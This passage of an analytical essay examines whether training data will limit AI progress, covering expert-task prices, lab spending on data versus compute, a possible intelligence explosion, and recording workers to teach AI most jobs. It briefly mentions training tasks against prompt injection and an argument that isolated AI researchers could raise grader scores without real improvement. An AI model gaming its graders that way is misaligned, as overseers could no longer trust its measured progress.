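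If that pattern holds, weak transfer will be the biggest problem for the parts of office work that people rarely write down. But most of these experiments used small models and a few kinds of short problem, so they can't rule out that thousands of realistic environments would produce the broad transfer Mechanize predicts.

### What developers pay for tasks

Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A task sold exclusively to one buyer costs four to five times as much as one the supplier can also sell to competitors.

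Erdil and colleagues argued in August 2025 that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, because a bad task wastes so much computing time. xAI charged $15 for a million tokens from its Grok 4 model. At that price, an attempt of 500,000 tokens costs $7.50, and a group of 64 attempts costs $480. A developer who uses the task in five training runs spends $2,400, so saving a few hundred dollars on the task would make little sense.

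The argument is sound, but $2,400 may be far too high, because it is based on a selling price of $15. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026. If xAI had similar margins, the computing itself would cost about $360. The $2,400 figure applies only if a developer could otherwise have sold that computing time to customers.

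Sales of expert data have grown quickly. Mercor, which recruits professionals to write tasks, rubrics and sample answers, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build AI models. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its gross revenue to the experts for their time, which comes to about $410 million for those six months. Sacra, which analyzes private companies, estimates that Mercor's sales had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October.

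Chinese laboratories buy from the same suppliers. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* reports an estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk traces the figure to two data entrepreneurs, who relied on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Mercor received about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese customers, which was at most $12 million. AfterQuery, a smaller supplier, received at least $50 million a year from them. Even if Mercor's Chinese sales were $12 million every quarter, the two companies together would account for only about a fifth of the estimate. The rest would have to come from sales by Surge AI, Turing and others.

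Much of this trade is in ready-made datasets that a supplier can sell to several customers, so a second laboratory can use the same tasks without anyone writing new ones.

### Spending on data and on compute

Douglas used suppliers' revenue to illustrate his remark that AI companies favour compute over data, but figures for the laboratories' own spending allow a better comparison. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026.

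| Spending | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use (Tom's Hardware's minimum estimate) | First half of 2026 | $5.93 billion |
| Mercor's revenue from all model developers | First half of 2026 | $0.56 billion |
| Anthropic's possible spending on RL environments | Year from September 2025 | over $1 billion |
| OpenAI's compute for research and development | 2026 (projected) | $19 billion |

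Mercor's sales to all AI developers in those six months were less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone spent on compute for training, research and internal use. If Anthropic spent its planned $1 billion on environments evenly over the year, it spent about 12 times as much on this compute as on environments.

Nobody has published a total for the laboratories' data spending, but even a generous guess puts it well below their compute spending, consistent with Douglas's description. At Sacra's annual rate of $3 billion and the earlier share of 91%, Mercor would sell $2.7 billion a year to model developers. If its rivals together sold twice that amount, the total would be about $8 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone would spend about $31 billion a year on compute for research and development, if Anthropic's first-half spending is doubled to estimate its full year.

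The balance also shows little sign of reversing. Anthropic's spending on this compute grew nearly fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Sacra's figures imply that Mercor's sales grew about fourfold in the first ten months of 2026, but some of that business may have switched from Scale AI, which Forbes reports has moved its investment away from data labelling.

Low spending on data shows that its price is not holding the leading laboratories back. They could double their purchases for a fraction of what they spend on chips. Villalobos and colleagues expected spending on data to overtake spending on compute if data became the bottleneck, but laboratories still spend more on compute.

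But a small budget does not prove that good data is plentiful. A laboratory can't spend more if its suppliers can't check more tasks without lowering quality, which is the limit suppliers described to Barber and Denain. Suppliers' revenue also leaves out tasks that laboratories write themselves, and one founder said laboratories were doing substantially more of this. If a supplier sells the same dataset to five laboratories, each may pay little for something that took months to make.

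Rising sales are also ambiguous, because they may come from higher prices or from more experts at work. A shortage should raise the price of comparable tasks or lengthen the wait for them. The price range of $200 to $2,000 is no higher than Erdil and colleagues' forecast, which is weak evidence against a severe shortage of the tasks that suppliers know how to make. These prices aren't evidence about skills for which nobody can yet write a reliable scorer, because there are no such tasks for laboratories to buy.

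## Whether data would slow AI systems that do AI research

AI research requires several skills that nobody knows how to score, such as judging which experiments deserve scarce computing time. Laboratories can't buy practice in these skills as readily as they buy programming tasks, because there is no way to score the results. A shortage of this data could have an outsized effect, because many forecasts of very fast progress assume that AI will take over AI research before it learns most other jobs.

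These forecasts describe a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems find better algorithms, those algorithms make the systems better at research, and progress accelerates even though the amount of hardware stays about the same. Forethought's essay on shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage is mainly about whether they would prevent such an explosion. Its author, Tom Davidson, accepts that they could delay the start considerably. Once the explosion has begun, he expects them to slow progress somewhat but not to stop it from accelerating.

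### Matching human researchers

Davidson dates the start from what he calls AI-human parity. He imagines two versions of one company. The first has its AI systems but no human researchers, and the second has its researchers but no AI developed after 2020. The company reaches parity when both versions would need the same time to make a year's worth of progress at the pace of 2020 to 2025.

He adapted this milestone from Ajeya Cotra. In Planned Obsolescence, she guessed that AI would be able to make at least some research progress unaided within a couple of years and would reach parity a couple of years after that. She thought the earlier milestone could pass unnoticed because no company would hand its research to AI systems that could barely do it.

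Progress should speed up noticeably around parity, because people and AI systems are good at different things. Davidson guesses that together they would contribute ten times as much research work as the people alone. Experiments also need compute, so if work and compute matter equally, ten times the work would make software progress only about 3x faster (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2). He estimates that AI progress as a whole, which also depends on hardware growth, would be about 2x faster.

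METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was also about 2x, but that does not show the company has reached parity. At OpenAI, agents still failed at more than half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. A company can apparently get a large speed-up from AI systems that could not replace its researchers.

### The shortage before parity

Davidson thinks a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research in the period before parity. In his view, limits on the quantity and quality of text already reduce the gains from scaling up pretraining, and gaps in what the text covers could be a further obstacle. Developers have plenty of code to train on but very little material that shows research judgement. Published papers usually report the experiments that worked and rarely record which ideas the researchers rejected and why. Researchers may also need months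 to find out whether they chose the right direction.

The length of the delay depends partly on how well skills transfer between tasks. If practice at programming and mathematics also improves research judgement, developers may need little special data. Davidson thinks skills learned through reinforcement learning still transfer fairly poorly. If that continues, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of a large and varied job. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues give some support to this worry, because their models made substantial gains on less familiar kinds of problem only by practising them directly.

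Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, expects a longer delay. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer, he lists skills such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of research projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of the knowledge behind them exists only in people's heads. Reed suspects that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings before they could begin, and their first attempt to use them would fail. He thinks such obstacles could add several years. A software explosion doesn't depend on making more chips, so chip-making is a poor example here, but the same difficulty could arise with the people who manage large training runs.

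Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments, told Transformer that the need for human expertise severely limits how fast it can build them. For example, the company makes tasks that teach models to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads. Experts in attacking AI systems have to write these tasks, and there are few to hire. People who can lead AI research are also scarce, but the leading laboratories already employ many of them.

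*Long form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* argues that an automated programmer must work reliably on projects lasting months, and that a lack of suitable data could delay this by years or even decades. Recent progress makes the longer delays look unlikely. METR's time horizon has reached up to 27 hours and is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a month of work (about 167 hours) in nine or ten months and six months of work (about 1,000 hours) in around 19 months. But the 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers, and the trend could break once models need experience of long projects that nobody has recorded.

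AI companies have an advantage in automating AI research that they lack in most other fields, because the work happens in their own offices. They can watch an AI system fail at research, ask an expert what went wrong and build a task to correct it. Davidson makes this point about the period after parity, but it applies just as well before. He doesn't estimate how long a shortage of data might delay parity. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) writes that he now expects AI to automate AI research from end to end. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he knows the work well but also has a stake in it.

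### Why quantity may matter less

Davidson does not expect the amount of data to be a serious limit after parity. Forecasts of a software explosion extrapolate from past software progress, which he defines as getting the same ability from less compute and less data. That kind of progress doesn't require ever larger datasets.

A huge increase in data would not be possible with a fixed amount of compute, because under the formula C = 6ND, a company that trains on ten times as many tokens has to make its model ten times smaller. Davidson allows for one substantial increase in reinforcement learning, where a model may take hundreds or thousands of steps before it gets a score. Scoring each step would provide much more feedback per task, but he expects this to be a one-off gain.

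Davidson's argument about quantity does not remove the need for better data. In Patel and Han's experiment, changing the dataset saved far more compute than changing the model recipe. Much of the trend that forecasters extend may therefore come from improvements in data quality. Davidson accepts this, and writes that if quality becomes much harder to improve during an explosion, existing forecasts, including his own, have been too aggressive.

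### Techniques that nobody has written about

One of the two slowdowns Davidson expects comes from new ideas. Today's models understand the transformer because they were trained on a vast number of posts, tutorials and programs about it, of which the original paper was a tiny part. When an AI system invents something equally important, no such writing will exist. It may also invent programming languages and ways of organising research that make existing practice environments out of date. AI could therefore match human researchers at today's methods, then fall behind them again at methods it invented. Davidson calls the extra work of catching up a "paradigm tax".

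Human researchers also have to learn new techniques, but they need fewer examples. Davidson expects AI at parity with them to make up for slower learning with greater numbers, speed and knowledge. One objection is that if some parts of AI research have very little data, AI would seem to need to learn from as few examples as people do before it could reach parity at all. He replies that people would in practice keep doing those parts. If they didn't, he argues, AI would get by through constant checking and testing, at a high cost, and its strengths elsewhere would compensate.

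An AI system could write up its discovery for the next model's training data, but Davidson thinks a few papers would not be enough. The system would have to produce a large and varied collection of explanations, programs and worked examples, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. In Yu and Xiong's tests of rewriting, the gains ended after about three rounds, which supports Davidson's caution. But a new algorithm offers more to write about than an old web page, because AI systems can run it under different conditions and record the results, giving the next model new facts as well as new wording.

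Learning within a session could also reduce the cost, because a developer could give the system a guide to each new technique. Davidson considers this kind of learning much less flexible than a person's and says it doesn't work over periods as long. He expects it to improve, along with training methods and synthetic data, and thinks these improvements will keep the problem from halting progress.

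Companies will adopt a technique only if its benefits exceed the cost of teaching AI to use it. Davidson points out that being selective doesn't avoid the slowdown, because a company that skips a promising technique loses the progress it would have brought.

### Data better than the best human work

The other slowdown starts at what Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling, roughly the best data that developers can easily get from experts or from things people have built. He places a skilled undergraduate's demonstrations below it. Most past improvements brought data closer to the ceiling, as developers filtered out bad pages and hired better experts. For instance, OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples.

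Automated researchers could speed up improvement below the ceiling, a point Patel and Han credit to Ryan Greenblatt in the Dwarkesh Podcast write-up of their experiment. Many past dataset improvements look like ones that AI could find by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. These tests can take little compute. Patel and Han's largest budget was 10^19 FLOP, so one run of 10^26 FLOP uses as much compute as ten million tests of that size. But small tests can mislead, as Mohri and colleagues showed with filters that helped small models and held back larger ones. Selection also can't produce examples better than the best ones already in the collection.

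To go further, AI has to produce examples better than any in its training data. Developers can have a model work on a problem for a long time, then train the next model to reach an equally good answer quickly. That model can produce still better answers when it thinks for a long time, and the developers can repeat the process.

This works only if more thinking keeps producing better answers. James Tillman argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, November 2026) that early reasoning models' answers stopped improving once the models had thought for as long as they ever had in training. Some newer models' answers keep improving well beyond that point. Tillman thinks developers began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to be easier in fields where partial progress is easy to recognise, such as mathematics and cybersecurity.

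Setting a problem and checking the answer can also be easier than solving it, so an expert can write a task that she could not complete herself. A correct solution then becomes training data above her own level. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude and Levent Alpöge produced in November 2026 is an extreme example, because no person had found one before and a computer could check it. Research judgement is much harder to teach this way, since the only reliable check may be to pursue an idea for months.

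Davidson expects a one-time slowdown when AI reaches the ceiling, because making good data is harder than collecting it. But developers have been approaching the ceiling in many fields for some time, and he reasons that if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect must be small. The rapid gains of 2026 are consistent with that, although bigger budgets and new methods could have hidden a larger effect.

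Davidson also considers the more optimistic possibility that data gets gradually harder to improve as it nears the ceiling. In that case, past progress already includes some of the slowdown. The extra difficulty would stop growing above the ceiling, and progress could then accelerate more than forecasts suggest. He leans towards the less optimistic version, in which the difficulty rises suddenly.

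### Whether progress would still accelerate

Davidson would be surprised if these slowdowns made an explosion take more than twice as long. He also claims that the explosion would still accelerate, because the slowdowns make every step harder by about the same amount. In his example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If each step took 50% longer, they would take six months and a month and a half, so the second would still be four times faster.

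The table shows the same reasoning applied to a slower explosion, in which each step would take half as long as the one before. The numbers are illustrative.

| Handicap from data | Step 1 (months) | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Every step takes 3 months longer | 15 | 9 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 1.5x at first, then 1.5 times larger at each step | 18 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 7.6 |
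| 1.5x at first, then twice as large at each step | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 1.5x at first, then three times as large at each step | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.8 |

If data limits slow AI research by the same percentage each time, progress still accelerates, as Davidson says. If the slowdown grows by half each time, progress accelerates less, and if it doubles each time, progress stops accelerating.

The limit is a doubling only because the steps in this example would otherwise halve. If each step would otherwise take a fraction s of the time of the one before, and the handicap grows by a factor g per step, then each actual step takes s × g times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates only if s × g is below 1. If each step would otherwise be 10% shorter than the last, s is 0.9, and a handicap that grew by about 11% per step would be enough to end the acceleration. Davidson's conclusion is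 therefore much safer if the explosion would have been strong without the handicap.

Researchers disagree about how strong the feedback loop from AI systems doing AI research would be. They often describe it with a number called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for directly testing the assumptions behind such estimates, including how much of past software progress came from data.

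### Whether the handicap would stay constant

Davidson expects a constant handicap mainly because AI can run out of better human examples only once. After that, every step has to do without them, so the second step loses no more help than the first. The argument is sound on this point, but the effort needed to replace those examples could still change from one step to the next.

The difficulty of making training data might stay the same or even fall, because the AI systems that make the data also improve. Each generation only needs to produce examples somewhat better than its ordinary work, and this may be no harder for a more capable system than it was for its predecessor.

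It might also rise, because better work can be harder to check. For example, Reed reports in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. He argues that AI systems doing research while cut off from the outside world could keep improving their scores without improving at the real task. The danger is smaller for AI research than for most jobs, because a company can train a model with a new algorithm and see whether it works better. The danger is larger for decisions whose results take a long time to appear.

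Good data has become more expensive. Developers began with cheap web text, then paid people to rate answers, and now pay experts hundreds or thousands of dollars per task. A commenter on an Epoch AI newsletter expects laboratories to have spent tens of billions of dollars on RL environments by the time AI automates research, and doubts there will be a software-only explosion largely for that reason. AI systems could take over much of this work, but they would need compute to do it. Transformer reports guesses that making data already uses about 20% of AI companies' compute. If that share doubled twice, the compute left for everything else would fall from 80% to 60% and then to 20%.

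Davidson describes the paradigm tax in two ways. In his summary, every new paradigm starts with no body of writing about it, so the tax recurs at about the same rate. In his main argument, AI eventually learns well enough from small amounts of data that the tax disappears. Progress could accelerate in either case, but the second depends on sample efficiency improving in time.

One reader who commented on Forethought's newsletter argues that judgement about a changing field goes out of date, so researchers have to rebuild it from a few recent examples. If so, an intelligence explosion might be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. That would be a serious problem for Davidson's account, because he expects the explosion itself to produce such learning. His best answer is that large numbers of fast AI researchers can make progress on sample efficiency before they match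 people at it, but no experiment has yet shown how much progress they would make.

A handicap can also add a fixed number of months to each step, rather than a fixed percentage, and Davidson's argument doesn't separate the two. If each step needs three extra months to gather experience with a new technique, the steps in the table keep getting shorter but never fall below three months. More AI researchers would not help if the delay came from an experiment that takes that long to run. Davidson has good reason to think AI could produce text and practice tasks faster as it improved, but that reason doesn't apply to every kind of evidence a researcher needs.

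A shortage of compute could stop the acceleration even if data did not. Davidson concedes that this is plausible, because many algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs. He suggests that software progress might be half as fast if training compute were held constant, which would halve r. An r of 1.5, for example, would become 0.75, and progress would gradually slow. He counts this as a limit on compute, even though larger runs also tend to use more data. This is reasonable, because a company with unlimited data but no additional chips would face the same problem.

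## Whether AI could get the data to learn most jobs

AI companies can watch their own researchers at work, but not the people who settle insurance claims or repair boilers. Most of that work leaves no public record of how people do it. AI systems could therefore take over AI research and still have too little data on almost every other occupation.

Reed thinks programming is the main exception. Code is the finished work itself, and programmers share vast amounts of it on sites such as GitHub. For most other tasks, such as closing a round of start-up funding, the web has descriptions and advice rather than the work itself. He compares learning from these to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. He says Claude can write convincing strategy advice for the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

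Suppose a model had to learn to handle insurance claims. The insurer keeps the handler's final letters. The model would also need to know which documents she opened, why she asked for a second estimate, and whether the claim later turned out to be fraudulent. Different people hold this information, and some of it nobody has recorded:

| What a model would need | Who has it now |
|---|---|
| Steps on the screen | Usually nobody, though employers can record them |
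| Reasons for decisions | The worker, and partly the employer, in emails, chats and recorded meetings |
| Outcomes | Employers, customers, hospitals or courts, often months later |
| Physical movements | Almost nobody |

### Three hundred years of experience in four months

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that developers could collect this data quickly. He assumes that a software intelligence explosion has already produced AI that learns from about as few examples as people do, or fewer. For each job, 1,000 people could then record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras. Within four months, AI would have 300 years of experience of that job.

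The calculation is correct. A thousand people working for a third of a year do 333 years of work, or about 690,000 hours at 40 hours a week. Covering all 867 detailed occupations in the US government's classification, with a thousand people each, would take about 870,000 people. Paying each of them $10,000 would cost less than half of the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026.

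How useful the recordings would be depends on how much more data the AI needs than a person does:

| Data needed, compared with a person | What 333 years of recordings are worth |
|---|---|
| The same | 333 years of a person's experience |
| 100 times as much | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 times as much | 4 months |
| 100,000 times as much | 7 hours |

If a person takes three years to become good at a job, the recordings would be enough even for an AI that needs 100 times as much data. So Davidson's plan doesn't require AI to learn as efficiently as people. It would fail if AI needed close to 100,000 times as much data as a person, which is the ratio between how much models and people read. But a model that has already been trained broadly would probably need a smaller multiple to learn a job.

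The recordings would cover many workers, but each for only a short time. A problem that each worker faces once in ten years would appear about 33 times, but no recording would cover a year-long project from start to finish. Some knowledge is also specific to one position, such as which supplier to trust. Davidson expects AI to learn this more slowly, by shadowing the person who does the job.

### Whether learning methods carry over

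Davidson's plan requires a learning method developed on digital tasks to work on very different ones. He argues that learning methods generalise much better than the models they produce, although people often doubt that a method would transfer because trained models generalise poorly. The method behind AlphaZero produced expert players of both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Researchers designed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. People do string theory with learning abilities that evolved for life on the savannah.

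AI companies also have an advantage over evolution, because they can aim for transfer and measure it. They could develop a method on programming and mathematics and test it on the game World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software, a convoluted government IT system and a few real jobs. They could then revise it until it worked on all of them.

Davidson's examples are good evidence that a learning method can carry over to new fields, but only human learning suggests that its sample efficiency carries over too. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games to learn chess and had to be trained from scratch for Go, and both games have exact rules and a clear result. The transformer needed large collections of images to learn image recognition. People learn new fields from few examples, but they also designed school subjects and office jobs to suit human learners, so those jobs might be harder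 for an AI to learn. Davidson's tests would show this if they included enough real jobs.

### Data that does not exist

Reed objects that greater sample efficiency doesn't help when there is no data to learn from. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, teaching AI to program would take tens of billions of hours of labour, and he thinks most jobs lack data in the same way. Ten billion hours is more than 14,000 times what Davidson proposes to record for each job. But Reed's guess assumes today's talent and compute, while Davidson assumes far better learning methods. The difference shows how heavily Davidson's case depends on those methods.

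Recording people at work would create much of the missing data. Reed accepts in a footnote that a company like Anthropic could build factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks this would be expensive, and that AI could improve only as fast as the company expanded into the real economy. So he and Davidson agree that companies could make such recordings but disagree about how long this would take.

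They disagree more deeply about information that nobody can record yet. Reed borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that people reveal their preferences through their actions in a market. Nobody knows how customers will react to a new product until a company offers it, so a simulation can't supply the answer. Reed spends weeks planning his strategy for Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game, and finds the plan useless about five minutes in. He expects an AI that has improved itself inside a data centre to be similarly unprepared for the outside world. He also doubts that AI researchers cut off from real problems could tell which of two learning methods was better.

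This argument is persuasive for work that depends on how other people react, such as winning an election. It is less persuasive for handling insurance claims, where most cases resemble earlier ones and the insurer knows how those turned out. Reed and Davidson could both be right, because Reed argues that AI will not soon become superhuman in every field, while Davidson asks how soon it could do the work that employees already do.

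Reed may also underestimate what AI can learn from recordings alone. Dreamer 4, for example, learned from recordings of Minecraft without ever playing it. But jobs change, unlike the rules of Minecraft. Companies' use of AI may itself change which tasks people need to do, a point Reed credits to Herbie Bradley.

### Why companies might refuse to share

OpenMined, a non-profit, argues that private data is plentiful. It estimates that AI has used less than 0.01% of all data, and that people, companies and governments hold more than 180 zettabytes (180 trillion gigabytes) that AI hasn't used. OpenMined builds privacy tools for sharing such data, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Bytes are also a poor measure of what a model could learn, since an hour of high-definition video can take up as much space as several thousand novels. OpenMined's stronger point is that useful data is scattered.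 Hospitals, insurers, biobanks and patients each hold part of the health records that a medical model would need.

Many companies have a good reason to keep their data private. It may give them an advantage over their competitors, who could end up using an AI trained on it. Forethought says the best sales pitch to business customers today is a promise never to train on their data.

Davidson thinks AI companies could overcome this by paying a business more than it ever expects to earn, perhaps in their own shares, because the resulting AI would be valuable across the whole economy. He is more confident in exclusive deals, in which an AI trained on one company's data works only for that company. These deals would protect the company's advantage but slow down learning. If a problem comes up once a week, one employer would need 19 years to collect a thousand cases, while 100 employers sharing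 their records would need ten weeks.

One company's refusal to share data matters less if its competitors share theirs. If five out of twenty insurers sold recordings, AI could learn whatever all insurers do the same way, and the other fifteen would protect only what they do differently. Davidson also expects companies in competitive industries to find it hard to hold out once a rival has adopted AI. He guesses that AI would learn most work in these industries within a year of the explosion, though he allows that distrust, staff resistance and slow management could get in the way. His guess doesn't cover government offices or other employers that face little competition.

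### What companies have sold so far

A market for workplace records already exists. The best-documented sale is by Spirit Airlines, an American budget airline that closed in May 2026. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* that a bankruptcy judge let Google buy the airline's internal data for $10 million to train AI. IBTimes UK's *Over 120 US Lawmakers Urge Google* puts the archive at about 500 million chat messages, 100 million emails and 30 million lines of code. Google therefore paid less than two cents per chat message or email, even if the code was worth nothing. Two data suppliers also made offers, Mercor for $7.5 million and Micro1 for $12.5 million, according to Shao (2026) in *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid*.

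Companies that are still operating also sell their data. *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data within 12 months. Inc. Russia says Micro1 usually pays $100,000 to $2 million for a mid-sized company's data, so $1 billion would buy data from between 500 and 10,000 such companies. One seller, the recruitment company VanHack, handed over its Slack messages, internal documents and customer database. *Don’t Delete Your Old Slack* (Small, 2026) reports that about 200 businesses a day sign up with Micro1 to explore a sale, a rate that would reach 10,000 in 50 days, although small businesses rarely qualify.

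Some companies refuse to sell their internal data. Financial News' *Is My Messenger Chat Training AI?* (2026) reports that the software start-up Warmly turned down four offers of up to $300,000 for its code and staff messages.

These sales don't yet test Davidson's idea that AI companies could buy what makes a business special. Two million dollars is far less than most healthy mid-sized companies expect to earn in future, so the sellers probably don't regard old messages as their main advantage. The messages record some of the reasons for decisions but few of the steps people took on their screens.

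Micro1 also freezes a company's data at a certain date and supplies it as a simulation in which a model can practice working from that point. This provides some of the practice that Reed thinks AI companies lack. But the records only show what followed from the employees' own choices, so if the model quotes a customer a different price, nobody knows whether the customer would have accepted it.

### Legal limits and staff resistance

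A company that holds data may not have the right to sell it. Mondaq's *Selling Company Data For AI Training* explains that emails often contain other companies' confidential information, and that a seller must keep the privacy promises it made when it collected the data. Slack's terms bar outside app makers from training language models on data they get through its programming interface. California law treats the sale of workplace messages as a sale of personal information unless the seller removes identifying details, which is hard to do across millions of messages.

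Removing sensitive records can also remove valuable ones. Spirit's flight attendants dropped their objection after Google agreed to exclude data including health records, drug tests, and safety and disciplinary files. That protects staff, but an airline records its mistakes in its safety files, and a model could learn a lot from them. The leader of a pilots' union warned that people would stop reporting safety problems if they no longer trusted their reports to stay secret, so selling such data could make future records worse.

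In April 2026 Meta told its employees in the United States that it would log their keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements and take occasional pictures of their screens, according to iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*. Meta wanted to improve its models at basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus. Mathur (2026), in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, reports that more than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme. Meta suspended it after an engineer found that people across the company could see the data, which included private conversations. Two months later the programme was still suspended, and Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the recordings.

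Meta has enough staff to collect a lot of data this way. If the software had run on 20,000 computers for two months, it would have covered more than 3,000 years of work, ten times what Davidson proposes for each job. The programme failed because of problems with trust and security, even though US rules are fairly permissive. American employers generally only have to tell staff about this kind of monitoring, while European law is much stricter, according to TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents*.

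Developers can avoid some of these obstacles by going directly to workers. OpenAI reportedly asked contractors to upload presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs after removing confidential material (News Ghana, *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training*). A company can also let a model read its documents during a task without letting the developer train on them. OpenMined cites an OpenAI feature that connects ChatGPT to a company's Slack and Google Drive. The model can then use private knowledge it never saw in training.

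### Data for robots

For manual work, developers also need records of movement. In the 2025 interview with Patel, Douglas said that robots lagged behind coding assistants mainly because the internet and GitHub provided data for learning to code, and nothing comparable existed for movement. He thought that if developers had motion-capture recordings of a reasonable share of the population going about their daily lives, robotics would be on track to be solved as quickly as programming.

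Douglas was disagreeing with a common explanation of Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract reasoning is easier for machines than movements any child can make. The explanation is that movement is harder because evolution spent so long perfecting it. Douglas called the paradox "a little bit fake", but he still thought there might be about a decade in which AI could do office work but not manual work.

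Douglas's explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Patel later pointed out that people need very little practice to operate today's robots by remote control. A better learning method might therefore help as much as more recordings.

Carmakers have begun trying out humanoid robots in their factories, but success at one task in one factory is weak evidence that a robot could learn many other tasks. Factory work also demands high reliability. A robot that handled 1,000 parts a day with 95% success would mishandle 50. Recordings of movement may still be the quickest way to make robots reliable and teach them more kinds of work.

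Companies are already paying for videos of physical tasks. Micro1 pays people to film themselves doing household tasks, and the humanoid robot maker 1X is one of its customers, according to Business Today's *Meet Ali Ansari*. Video shows where a hand moved but not how hard it gripped, so robots will still have to learn some things by touch. Simulation can help more with physical tasks than in Reed's examples, because developers know the laws of physics much better than they know how customers will behave.

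### Results that take time

In some jobs, feedback comes slowly however much data a company can buy. Biologists, for example, often have to wait for cells to grow. If an experiment takes two weeks, a laboratory could run 10,000 at once but complete only 26 rounds in a year. If each round depends on the results of the one before and the work needs 100 rounds, it will take almost four years. More AI researchers might choose better experiments and so need fewer rounds, but they couldn't make the cells grow faster. Farming has the same problem where there is only one harvest a year.

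Douglas expected developers to get round this in many fields by running enough attempts in parallel. That works only when the attempts don't depend on one another.

Slow feedback is a smaller obstacle to matching people than to surpassing them. Doctors also have to wait to see whether a treatment works, and hospitals already have records of what happened to the patients they treated ten years ago. An AI with access to those records could learn from them without waiting another ten years, but it would learn little about treatments no doctor had tried.
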